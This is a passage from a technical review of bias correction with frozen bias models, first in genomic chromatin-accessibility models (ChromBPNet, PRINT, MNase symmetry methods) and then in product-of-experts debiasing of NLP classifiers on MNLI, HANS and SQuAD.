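DNase-seq uses the enzyme DNase I and ATAC-seq uses Tn5, and the two enzymes prefer different DNA sequences. If the correction works, models trained separately on DNase-seq and ATAC-seq data from the same cells should agree more closely after it. Pampari and colleagues tested this on 30,000 peaks that the two assays share in K562 cells. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1, was 0.81 between the measured profiles, 0.58 between the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 between the corrected predictions.

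The drop from 0.81 to 0.58 comes from removing sampling noise, not from bias correction, since the uncorrected predictions still contain both enzymes' preferences. If two experiments each recorded ten cuts in a segment and no two cuts fell on the same base, the distance between them would be 1, even if the underlying profiles were identical. Another of Pampari and colleagues' experiments gives an idea of how large this effect is. They randomly discarded reads from a GM12878 ATAC-seq dataset of 572 million reads and trained a new model on each reduced set.

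| Reads kept | Median distance of measured profiles from the full data | Median distance of predicted profiles from the full-data model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 0.3 | 0.147 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 0.145 |
| 50 million | 0.6 | 0.153 |
| 25 million | 0.7 | 0.156 |
| 5 million | 0.9 | 0.190 |

With 50 million reads, the measured profiles differed from the full data by 0.6, even though the cells and the enzyme were the same. Much of the 0.81 difference between the assays is therefore probably noise. The last column shows roughly how closely two separately trained models can be expected to agree. By that standard, a difference of 0.26 between two assays is quite small.

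Disconnecting the bias models does cause the drop from 0.58 to 0.26, but part of that drop could come from smoothing. Enzyme preferences make a profile jagged, and anything that flattens two jagged profiles brings them closer together. Suppose one model predicts shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 at four positions, and the other predicts 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The distance between them is about 0.53. Averaging the first two positions together, and the last two together, makes both profiles flat and reduces the distance to zero without using any information about either enzyme.

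Two baselines that Pampari and colleagues do not report would help to settle how much of the agreement comes from this. One is to blur the uncorrected predictions until they are as smooth as the corrected ones, and compare the assays again. The other is to compare the corrected ATAC-seq profile at one peak with the corrected DNase-seq profile at a different peak, which would show how alike any two corrected profiles are.

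The corrected footprints still differ between assays in ways that heavy smoothing would have erased. DNase-seq footprints are 25 to 35 bases wide, while ATAC-seq footprints are 35 to 40. The DNase-seq footprints are also deeper and more finely structured. These differences are reasonable, since DNase I is the smaller enzyme.

The profile contribution scores also agree better after correction, with the distance between the assays falling from 0.15 to 0.10. Smoothing is a less likely explanation for this, because these scores describe which input bases matter, not where the cuts fall. But the scores already agreed fairly well before correction, so they had less room to improve. The count contribution scores didn't change.

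Across motifs, the heights of the corrected footprints have a correlation of 0.98 between the assays. This is weaker evidence about profile shape than it looks, because Pampari and colleagues multiply each footprint by the motif's effect on the total number of cuts before measuring its height. A motif that strongly opens chromatin will therefore tend to get a tall footprint in both assays, and the totals needed little correction to begin with.

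### Recovering hidden bases from a profile

Cakmakci and Li measured how much a profile reveals about the DNA underneath it. They hid some of the bases in a 1,000-base segment and trained a network to fill them in from the remaining bases and the profile. They trained separate networks for measured profiles and for each model's predictions, then tested them on chromosomes left out of training. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

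For GM12878 ATAC-seq peaks, they compared measured profiles with predictions from two uncorrected models. One had the same architecture as ChromBPNet's remainder model but no accompanying bias model. The other was AlphaGenome, a far larger model that predicts thousands of kinds of genomic data.

| Profile given to the network | Accuracy with all bases hidden | Accuracy with 10–20% hidden |
|---|---|---|
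| None | about 25% (chance) | about 45% |
| Measured | about 50% | about 68% |
| Predicted by an uncorrected model | about 68–72% | about 99% or more |

The predicted profiles contain much more information about the sequence than the measured ones. This is probably because a prediction is an exact function of the sequence with no sampling noise, so even tiny differences between predicted shares can help identify a base.

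Hidden bases were much harder to recover from ChromBPNet's corrected predictions than from those of the uncorrected models, and accuracy was closer to that for measured profiles, in both GM12878 and K562. Predictions from the bias model alone revealed about as much as those of the uncorrected models. The bias model therefore seems to account for most of the fine detail that reveals the sequence, as one would expect if that detail came from Tn5's preference for particular bases.

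Even so, the test measures bias correction only indirectly, because it detects information about the sequence from any source, including sources other than Tn5. Cakmakci and Li ran the same test on ChIP-seq for the factor ELF1, which doesn't use Tn5. With 10–20% of the bases hidden, the network recovered about 90% of them from predicted profiles and 42% from measured ones. A large gap in accuracy between predicted and measured profiles can therefore arise when there is no Tn5 bias to remove. Smoothing could also lower the accuracy, because a flat profile would reveal nothing about the sequence, whether or not the model had learned any biology.

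It is also unclear whether a corrected profile should resemble measured data on this test. The measured profile contains both Tn5's preference and noise, and an ideal corrected profile would contain neither, so the two could give similar accuracy for unrelated reasons. However, bases were easier to recover from measured profiles in peaks than elsewhere, while recovery from the corrected predictions differed little between peaks, background and shuffled sequences.

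Among the ATAC-seq models, the corrected predictions also had the largest Jensen-Shannon distance from the measured profiles. This doesn't count against the correction, because the measured profiles include the enzyme pattern it is meant to remove. Cakmakci and Li advise a conservative reading and suggest only that training in stages can reduce the gap.

### Comparison with other corrections

TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC are established programs that adjust the measured cuts for enzyme bias before footprinting. Pampari and colleagues trained their uncorrected network on GM12878 profiles that each program had adjusted. Some of the bias remained in the predictions and contribution scores with both programs, and Tn5's motifs still dominated the profile scores with HINT-ATAC.

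The comparison is a little unfair to TOBIAS, because its adjusted profiles contain negative values. A network that predicts shares of cuts can't train on those, so Pampari and colleagues had to convert them to positive values, which may have contributed to the poor result. They therefore also tried TOBIAS's bias estimate inside ChromBPNet, in place of the usual frozen model, but Tn5's motifs still dominated. A bias model with a single filter, trained on closed chromatin, did better than TOBIAS but also left Tn5's motifs dominant. Only the bias model differed from standard ChromBPNet in these last two trials, so the two-part design evidently isn't enough unless the frozen bias model can represent Tn5's preference in detail.

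Pampari and colleagues also compared ChromBPNet with TOBIAS at CTCF motifs in liver cancer cells, using a model trained on ChIP-seq data as the reference. ChromBPNet's count scores correlated with the reference scores at more than 0.89, while TOBIAS's footprint scores correlated at only 0.2. This is good evidence that the contribution scores reflect binding. It is a weak test of bias factorization, because even the uncorrected network's count scores were free of enzyme motifs.

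A test with purified protein provides a firmer standard because the experimenter knows whether the protein is there. In *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025) stripped DNA of its proteins, added the factor pair MYC/MAX to some samples but not others, and cut all the samples with Tn5. TOBIAS gave similar footprint scores with and without MYC/MAX. Their own method, PRINT, detected strong footprints only in the samples with MYC/MAX.

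PRINT also uses a neural network to model Tn5's preference, but trains it on protein-free DNA. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed cuts, and Hu and colleagues report that it outperformed ChromBPNet's bias correction. Pampari and colleagues got better correction by training on closed chromatin. The two results may be compatible, because training on protein-free DNA gives a model an advantage in predicting cuts in such DNA that may not carry over to chromatin in a cell.

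## What if the bias cannot be observed on its own?

ChromBPNet's bias model has to train on data that contain little besides the enzyme's preference, because the remainder model learns only what the frozen bias model does not capture. Closed chromatin nearly meets this requirement for Tn5 and DNase I, although it sometimes contains bound proteins, and the alternatives also have problems. No part of the genome comes close to meeting it for MNase, the enzyme used to map nucleosomes.

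### A bias model that learns too much

If some of the training windows contain bound proteins, the bias model can learn the proteins' footprints along with the enzyme's preference. The earlier four-position example shows what happens next. There the enzyme favoured position 1, and something reduced the cuts at position 2 to a third of what they would otherwise have been. The table compares a bias model that has learned only the enzyme with one that has also learned half of the footprint and one that has learned all of it. (Half means half on the log scale, a reduction to 58% instead of 33%.)

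| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bias model, enzyme only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Its remainder model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bias model, half the footprint | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Its remainder model | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Bias model, whole footprint | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
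| Its remainder model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Once the bias model accounts for the whole footprint, the remainder model is flat, and anyone interpreting it would conclude that no protein affects the cuts here. In all three cases, multiplying the two sets of shares gives the observed shares, so the loss and accuracy are the same and can't be used to detect the problem.

The same problem distorts the totals. Suppose a motif raises the cuts in a segment from 150 to 500, and a bias model that has not learned the motif predicts 50 either way. The remainder model's total then rises from 100 to 450, a factor of 4.5. If the bias model has learned the motif and its prediction rises from 50 to 200, the remainder model's total rises only from 100 to 300, a factor of 3, and the motif looks weaker than it is.

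*Bias model training and quality check report*, the software's automatic output for one ATAC-seq bias model, lists 15 profile motifs. Eleven most closely match Tn5, three match CTCF, and one matches SPI1, a transcription factor important in blood cells. Transcription factor motifs are a bigger problem in the count scores, where the second most common motif belongs to SPI1 or its close relative SPIB and accounts for 2,928 of about 18,500 high-scoring stretches. The report includes the instruction "Do not use this bias model" for anyone who finds an obvious transcription factor motif.

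Finding such a motif takes some judgement. The software compares each motif with a catalogue of transcription factor and enzyme motifs and gives each match a q-value, an estimate of how likely it is to be a false match. According to the printed guidance, users can dismiss a match to a transcription factor if its q-value is above 0.0001. That rule would dismiss two of the three CTCF motifs, so the guidance also calls for comparing the patterns by eye. If users still can't decide, they can insert the suspected motif into random sequences and see whether the bias model predicts a footprint. This inspection is harder to trust because it depends on the catalogue, and an uncatalogued factor has no entry to match.

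One way to avoid this dependence is to compare the remainder model with the count scores of a network that has no bias model. If a motif is prominent in those scores but weak in the remainder model, the bias model has probably absorbed it.

### The limit on cuts can fail in both directions

The limit on cuts in background windows protects against contamination, but setting it too low can leave the bias model with a general preference for A and T. In the software's FAQ, Pampari recommends starting with a fraction of 0.5 for ATAC-seq and 0.8 for DNase-seq. Users then adjust it in steps of 0.1, lowering it while transcription factor motifs appear or raising it if the model has learned to favour A and T.

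To detect a preference for A and T, the software correlates the bias model's predicted totals with the measured totals in peaks. The correlation should be near zero, because the enzyme's preference has little to do with how open a peak is. A clearly negative value suggests that the model predicts too few cuts in the GC-rich peaks that are the most open. If the correlation is below −0.3, the software's guidance is to be cautious and check the remainder model's top ten motifs. If more than three are GC-rich, the bias model probably needs retraining with a higher limit. ChromBPNet training stops with an error if the correlation is below −0.5.

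This check can't detect contamination. The bias model that had learned SPI1 and CTCF had a correlation of 0.19 in peaks, so it passed easily, while the clean model that Pampari and colleagues trained on GM12878 had a correlation of −0.16. Contamination should raise the correlation, because a model that has learned those motifs predicts more cuts where the proteins have opened the chromatin. In background regions, both models had a correlation of 0.60. The contaminated model also predicted the shape of the profile in peaks slightly better, with a median Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.46 against 0.48, though differences in read depth could account for that.

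Adjusting the fraction only works if some value avoids both faults. In *Bias Model pearsonR<-0.5*, a question to the software's developers, LabMiceNoveda describes ATAC-seq data for which none of six values did. With fractions from 0.3 to 0.8, the correlation in peaks stayed below −0.5, so the software rejected all the models. At 0.5, the model had also learned known transcription factor motifs. Raising the limit should help with the first problem but worsen the second. The correlation was about −0.3 even in background regions, so the problem was present before the model was applied to peaks. In one control sample, only 5% of the reads fell in peaks. This may be part of the explanation, because peaks that barely stand out don't separate open from closed chromatin well.

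### Borrowed bias models and naked DNA

When the bias cannot be observed on its own, a researcher can borrow a bias model from another experiment. Pampari recommends choosing from experiments that used the same laboratory protocol and, among those, taking the one with the most similar tissue or the most reads. Pampari and colleagues tested borrowing by correcting data from GM12878 blood cells with a bias model trained on closed chromatin from HepG2, a liver cancer line. The corrected motifs had none of the G and C contamination that their naked-DNA model had left.

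Liu and colleagues used a single bias model, from a cluster of fetal heart cells, and kept the models for 189 of their 203 cell types. They dropped four models that predicted total cuts poorly, generally where there were few reads, and ten that had mostly learned simple, repetitive motifs. A poorly matched bias model could produce such motifs, but so could too little data.

Naked DNA contains no proteins, so a bias model trained on it cannot learn a footprint. But Tn5 may prefer different sequences in naked DNA than in chromatin. Suppose that in chromatin Tn5 cuts a site with an A or T at some position twice as often as a site with a G or C, but the naked-DNA model has learned a ratio of three. The combined model still has to predict a ratio of two, so the remainder model learns a ratio of two-thirds, which is a preference for G and C by a factor of 1.5. Neither the enzyme nor any protein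 has that preference. This would explain the G and C patterns that Pampari and colleagues found.

The same thing happens when a borrowed bias model is contaminated. If a liver model has learned the footprint of a liver protein, it will predict that footprint in blood cells that lack the protein, and the remainder model will have to learn a bump at the motif to cancel it. If both tissues share a footprint, such as CTCF's, the remainder model would not learn it because the bias model would already predict it.

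Hu and colleagues make the strongest case for measuring the bias on naked DNA. For PRINT, they chose 25 regions of the genome around important transcription factors and developmental genes. They grew copies of this DNA in bacteria, purified it, cut it with Tn5 under the same conditions as in their cell experiments, and pooled five replicates. Using only 25 regions concentrates the cuts, which makes the rate at each base easier to measure than in sparse background chromatin. The model trained on these cuts also predicted cuts in protein-free human genomic DNA, with a correlation of 0.92, so it had not just learned the peculiarities of those regions. On protein-free DNA, PRINT produced about a tenth as many false footprints as earlier methods. When Hu and colleagues added more of the protein pair MYC/MAX, the footprints at its weaker binding sites grew, as they should if the footprints reflect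 binding.

*Reproducible inference of transcription factor footprints in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq datasets* had earlier used the same approach, estimating Tn5's rate for every six-base sequence from protein-free human and fruit fly DNA.

These results don't settle whether to train on naked DNA or closed chromatin. Pampari and colleagues took their naked-DNA data from a public archive, without a matched protocol. Hu and colleagues used a matched protocol, but tested the bias model itself only on protein-free DNA. A good test would be to freeze PRINT's bias model inside ChromBPNet and look for G and C patterns in the corrected motifs. If the patterns remained, the protocol would be a less likely explanation for them. Until then, closed chromatin seems the better choice for correcting peaks, as long as someone has checked the bias model for protein motifs.

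### Using the two ends of a nucleosome

MNase-seq has no regions where the enzyme's bias can be observed on its own. MNase digests the DNA between nucleosomes and leaves the fragments that nucleosomes protect, so the ends of each fragment mark a nucleosome's edges. The enzyme cuts DNA rich in A and T more readily, but nucleosome positions also depend on sequence. Runs of A, for example, resist bending and often lie between nucleosomes. Many cuts near a run of A could therefore mean that the enzyme cuts that sequence readily, that nucleosomes rarely form there, or both. Training on closed chromatin would not help, because closed chromatin is full of nucleosomes, and their positions are what the assay measures.

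McAnany and colleagues found a way to separate the two in yeast. They trained one network to predict the left and right ends of the fragments as separate profiles, then used PISA to calculate each base's contribution to each position in each profile. They argue that a base that helps position a nucleosome should affect both of its ends equally, since the ends move together. The enzyme's preference depends only on the bases close to the cut, so a base near the left end can influence the enzyme there but not at the right end, about 150 bases away.

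Let l and r be the positions of a nucleosome's left and right ends, and let i be a base close to l. Write M_L(i→l) for the base's contribution to the left-end profile at l, and M_R(i→r) for its contribution to the right-end profile at r. Then

M_L(i→l) = nucleosome effect + enzyme effect,

M_R(i→r) = nucleosome effect,

and subtracting gives

enzyme effect = M_L(i→l) − M_R(i→r).

For example, if a base near the left end adds 0.5 to the logit at that end and 0.2 to the logit at the right end, then 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from the nucleosome and 0.3 from the enzyme. For bases near the right end, we subtract the contribution at the left end from the contribution at the right end. The subtraction works because the two causes add in the logits, and so do their contributions.

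McAnany and colleagues shift one grid of contributions until it best matches the other, which doesn't require finding each nucleosome first. When comparing the grids, they ignore a 60-base window where the enzyme's effect is strong. The best shift was 179 bases, close to the average fragment length in their data, and anything from 174 to 184 worked well. They then subtract one grid from the other and zero out every contribution from more than 13 bases away, because the enzyme should not respond to bases that far off.

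The remaining contributions at each position sum to a logit for the enzyme's preference there, apart from a roughly constant reference value that the softmax cancels. The softmax turns these logits into a synthetic bias profile. McAnany and colleagues trained a bias model on this profile, just as closed chromatin is used for ATAC-seq. They checked that the model had learned no transcription factor motifs, froze it, and trained a remainder model as in ChromBPNet. Computing contributions for the whole yeast genome took a few days on three graphics processors, but a synthetic profile from only 1,500 regions gave equivalent results, which matters for larger genomes.

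McAnany and colleagues note one exception to the symmetry. In a partial nucleosome, a base might shift one observed end without moving the nucleosome's centre, and the subtraction would wrongly attribute that effect to the enzyme. The bias model performed no differently when they restricted the calculation to regions with nucleosomes of uniform size, so the exception seems not to matter much in yeast. The method could also misclassify bias as biology if, for instance, the laboratory procedure favoured whole fragments with a certain GC content, because that would affect both ends alike.

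They compared their symmetry method with a bias model trained on MNase cuts in naked DNA and with seqOutBias, a statistical tool that adjusts the measured cuts before training. They averaged the contributions by distance, as they had for ATAC-seq, and looked for the spikes that MNase produces about 80 bases on either side of a nucleosome's centre. Both alternatives reduced the spikes, seqOutBias considerably, but neither reduced them as much as the symmetry method did.

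This comparison somewhat favours the symmetry method, because the test measures local contributions and the method defines bias as a local, one-sided contribution. A real nucleosome effect close to one end would count as leftover bias. Still, the result for naked DNA agrees with what Pampari and colleagues found for Tn5.

The motifs in the remainder model are better evidence that the correction kept the biological signal. They include the motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, two yeast proteins known to position nucleosomes, and runs of A. A correction that removed every preference for A and T would have removed the runs of A too.

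McAnany and colleagues also tested some predictions in living yeast. They used the model to choose three mutations near the gene *PHO5*, two of which created an Abf1 motif, and the nearby nucleosome moved as predicted. Only one of two further designs worked. An uncorrected model might have predicted the same shifts, so these results support the model's predictions of nucleosome positions more than they support its bias correction.

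### When one sequence does both

Repeats of the bases C and A are a harder case, because the Tn5 bias model and the remainder model both learned them. McAnany and colleagues view these as two separate effects. The difference in range gives that view some support, because Tn5's preference acts within about ten bases of a cut, while the repeat's effect in the remainder model covers about 100 bases.

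Range alone can't settle the matter, however, because a ChromBPNet bias model can use up to 155 bases to predict each position, so it could learn a dip of that width. Inspecting the motifs doesn't help either, since the software's guidance allows a bias model to contain "random repeats" as well as enzyme motifs, and a CA repeat would therefore pass inspection.

Suppose that in open chromatin a CA repeat reduces the cuts at its centre to 40% of the usual level. The enzyme might reduce them to 50%, and a biological effect might reduce them further to 80% of that (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). If the biological effect is absent from closed chromatin, the bias model learns 0.5 and the remainder model learns 0.8, as intended. If the effect is just as strong in closed chromatin, the bias model learns 0.4 and the remainder model learns no effect for the repeat. The combined prediction is 0.4 in both cases,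 so we can't tell from open chromatin data which has happened.

Researchers could use Tn5 to cut CA repeats in protein-free DNA and measure how much of the dip the enzyme produces alone, though its preference may differ there. To separate the enzyme's effect from the biological one, they need either data in which the biological cause is absent and the enzyme behaves as it does in peaks, or a well-supported symmetry like that of the nucleosome's two ends. Without either, they will attribute everything the bias model can predict to bias, because that model is trained first.

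## Has a frozen bias model worked for text classifiers?

Researchers studying text classifiers developed nearly the same design in 2019, years before ChromBPNet. They had an advantage because a text classifier's input often comes in parts, and a bias model given only one part can't learn anything that depends on the others. Researchers can't withhold the biology from a genomic bias model this way, because Tn5 and the transcription factors respond to the same bases.

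Most of this work concerns natural language inference. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and they often produced a contradiction by negating the premise. Words such as "not" therefore became a shortcut, the field's usual name for a nuisance signal that predicts the label. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. It labeled 61.8% of SNLI pairs and 52.5% of MNLI pairs correctly, whereas always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

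Word overlap is another shortcut, because a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. The standard test for this is HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs. Every word of each hypothesis appears in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow. For example, "The nurse thanked the driver" does not entail "The driver thanked the nurse".

### Fitting what the shortcut leaves over

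He, Zha and Wang train a bias model on features that should not be enough for the task, then freeze it while they train a second model. They use only the second model at test time. The two models' scores add as in ChromBPNet's profile rule, but over three labels instead of 1,000 positions, so the gradient again vanishes where the bias model already predicts the label. Papers in this field call the combination a product of experts and the second model the main or debiased model. This report calls the second model a remainder model.

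The remainder model in the table is BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text. The HANS columns give F1 scores for the pairs without entailment, and a low score means the classifier wrongly labels most of them "entailment".

| Bias model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, words reordered | HANS, run of words copied | HANS, whole clause copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
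| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Both sentences, word order ignored | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-picked overlap features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

These are large gains for a loss of three points or less on MNLI. But the largest gain on reordered words came from using a bias model that sees only the hypothesis. That model cannot detect overlap with the premise, so the gain can't come from dividing out the overlap shortcut. Perhaps the remainder model learned to compare the sentences more carefully because relying on the hypothesis alone reduced its training loss less. The gain may also be partly due to chance, since later studies found that HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. A better HANS score therefore doesn't show that the bias model captured the shortcut HANS tests.

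The design failed badly when the bias model could do nearly everything the remainder model could. He, Zha and Wang paired the bias model that ignores word order with a remainder model that also ignores it, and accuracy on SNLI fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. They also consider a planted clue that always reveals the label in training. The bias model then predicts every training example perfectly, so the remainder model gets no gradient and can only guess once the clue no longer predicts the label.

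### When the shortcut and the evidence are not independent

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the same product at about the same time and derived it from probability theory. Let B be the shortcut features of an example, R everything else about it, and c the label. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | B, R) ∝ p(c | R) · p(B | c, R).

Now assume that B and R are independent given the label, so that p(B | c, R) = p(B | c). A second use of Bayes' rule gives

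p(c | B, R) ∝ p(c | R) · p(c | B) / p(c).

If the labels are equally common, p(c) drops out and the right-hand side is a product of two predictions. The bias model gives p(c | B), so if the product fits the data, the remainder model must give p(c | R), the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

An example with two labels shows that the assumption is strong. Suppose contradiction and entailment are equally common, 80% of hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions, and 80% of those without it are entailments. The bias model then gives odds of 4 to 1 for contradiction when the hypothesis contains "not". For these pairs, a flexible remainder model trained on enough data learns the true odds divided by 4. The table gives probabilities of contradiction for the same pairs.

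| Relation between "not" and the other evidence | Other evidence alone | Truth, given both | Remainder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the label | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Other evidence always accompanies "not" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Source where "not" is right 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Source where "not" is right 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the method works, and the remainder model correctly recovers the predictive value of the other evidence. In the second row, the other evidence is as predictive as the shortcut, but because the bias model was trained first, the method attributes all of the predictive value to the shortcut. The same could happen with the CA repeats in chromatin.

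The last two rows describe a dataset that draws three-quarters of its pairs from photo captions, where "not" is a reliable sign of contradiction, and the rest from letters, where it is useless. The source alone doesn't predict the label, so the remainder model should stay at 0.50. Instead, it leans towards contradiction in captions and, to cancel the bias model's mistake, strongly against it in letters. Anyone who interpreted this model would find that it treats "not" as evidence of entailment in letters, although "not" isn't evidence of entailment in the language or in this dataset.

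Clark and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In most examples this token matched the correct label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second token, at the end, marked which kind of example it was. The bias model saw only the first token. Where that token was random, the remainder model gave the label matching it an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have averaged one third. On test data with random tokens, the remainder model's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for a model trained ordinarily and 78.9% for one trained on random tokens.

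The learned-mixin remedy multiplies the bias model's log-probabilities by a weight g(x) that the network learns for each example. In the two-label example, a weight of about 1.6 for captions and 0 for letters would leave the remainder model at 0.50 in both. In the experiment, accuracy rose to 75.8% with the learned-mixin.

However, a free weight partly undoes the freezing, because the network can set g(x) near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. This happened on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are short stretches of a given passage. Clark and colleagues added a penalty that forces the bias model to keep some influence, but they chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so the results in the last column below are probably too favourable.

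| Test | Ordinary training | Plain product | Learned weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (BERT) | 62.4 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| MNLI (BERT) | 84.2 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences added | 42.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary SQuAD | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.9 |
| Questions about pictures, with typical answers changed | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 |

### Answer position as the nuisance

In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) applied both versions to a positional shortcut in SQuAD. Answers tend to lie close to a word that the passage shares with the question. They trained BERT only on questions where the nearest shared word comes before the answer, then tested it on questions where that word comes after. Their bias model was another BERT whose only input was a string of ones and zeros marking which passage words also occur in the question.

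| F1 score | Shared word just before the answer (seen in training) | Just after (unseen) | Three or more words after (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| Plain product, position-only model | 83.2 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Learned weight, position-only model | 86.3 | 82.7 | 75.9 |
| Plain product, fixed rule | 85.6 | 25.2 | 59.1 |

The position-only model recovers about half of what BERT lost by training on the narrow set, compared with the 92.5 and 81.4 that BERT scores on the two unseen groups when it trains on all of SQuAD. The fixed rule in the last row gives equal probability to every position that fits the training pattern and zero to the rest. Its score probably collapses because a zero stays zero in the product whatever the remainder model predicts, so training never teaches the remainder model to avoid wrong answers at those positions.

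When Shinoda and colleagues trained on all of SQuAD, the plain product lowered the score for nearly all questions from 87.9 to 84.8. In ordinary text, being near a word from the question is a reasonable clue to the answer, so the correction probably removed useful information.

### Letting a weak model find the shortcut

All these bias models require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, instead trained a small network, TinyBERT, on the full task and relied on its limited capacity to make it learn shortcuts. TinyBERT has about 4 million parameters, against 110 million for BERT, and reached 67% on MNLI. They sorted 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, and most fit the two known shortcuts, which it had learned without guidance. In 43% of the examples, it had answered "contradiction" and the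 hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the sentences shared many words.

With TinyBERT as the frozen bias model, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment pairs, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Adding back some of the ordinary loss gave a compromise, with 41.4% on the non-entailment pairs and 83.3% on MNLI.

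Limiting a bias model's capacity is a crude way to separate shortcuts from real understanding, and there is no clear rule for how large the model should be. With a bias model of 41 million parameters, the remainder model scored 97% on the HANS pairs without entailment but only 3% on the pairs with it. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger bias model leaves less to learn from the examples it gets right. The remainder model had apparently learned mostly to contradict the bias model's predictions. *DBR* (2025) avoids this risk by using a single-layer bias model that takes only the strongest shortcut words in each example as input.

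### Does a correct bias model mean a biased example?

The product reduces the influence of every example that the bias model gets right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, object that an ordinary classifier may still learn something from such an example, because it may solve it differently from the bias model. They took examples that both BERT and a bias model answered correctly, deleted one token at a time, and recorded how much each deletion lowered the score of the right label. They counted an example as handled differently if the two models relied on different tokens. To set the threshold for this difference, they had two human annotators judge 1,000 examples.

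On MNLI, the models handled 32% of these examples differently, whether the bias model was hypothesis-only or TinyBERT. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against evidence, the share was about a third for a bias model that saw only the claim and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the bias model relied on the word "never", while BERT also used the matching verb in the premise. Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that a classifier that ignores this shortcut may be using another one.

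Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) support the objection with a more direct test in *UNMASK*. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected shortcut while keeping the meaning, then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts that were statistically clear in MNLI, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly, relied on six. A bias model trained on the dataset would have learned all ten, so a shortcut's presence in the data is poor evidence that a particular model uses it.

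Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, tried to repair the method by comparing which tokens the two models rely on for each example. They use mostly the product loss where the tokens are similar and mostly the ordinary loss where they differ. On HANS this scored 68.1%, the same as their rerun of Sanh and colleagues' product method, but kept more accuracy on MNLI (82.8% against 81.1%). On a version of FEVER that balances out the shortcut, it scored 67.0%, against 65.2% for a simpler mix of the two losses that ignores which tokens matter. Scores there varied by about two points between runs, so comparing tokens may have added little.

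### Recent evaluations

The gains have held up, but other methods now do better. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports five-run averages for each method. The product raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.7% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 83.8%. The paper's own method, which blends the activations of typical examples with those of examples that go against the shortcut, reached 75.6% on HANS. A larger BERT with ordinary training reached 73.8%, so a bigger model helped more than the bias model did.

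In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the product raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.0% for RoBERTa. The two teams' ordinary BERT classifiers differ by ten points on the same test, about as much as the method gains, so comparisons between papers are unreliable. On a dataset of online comments, the product raised BERT's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 66.0%, while retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised it to 71.8%.

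*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a smaller effect on SNLI. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. Despite the title, the method only reweights examples and does not multiply two predictions. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. A perfect classifier would agree with that model exactly as often as the model is right, so it is unclear what level of agreement to aim for.

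### Outputs improve while the shortcut stays inside

All these scores measure the classifiers' outputs. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained linear probes to tell from a classifier's activations whether a pair had the overlap shortcut. They measured how much the activations shorten a description of that property, where a ratio of 1 means the activations don't help. On MNLI, the ratio was 1.9 for BERT before any training on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training, 3.6 after product training with a frozen TinyBERT, and 4.2 when TinyBERT was trained alongside BERT.

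The increase with a frozen bias model, the version closest to ChromBPNet, is no larger than the variation between runs. But none of the methods tested on MNLI made overlap harder to read. A related method that improved HANS scores the most also raised the ratio the most, to almost 5. Korakakis and colleagues found that the ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.9 under the product, but their figures for the product are identical to those for another method, which may be a copying error.

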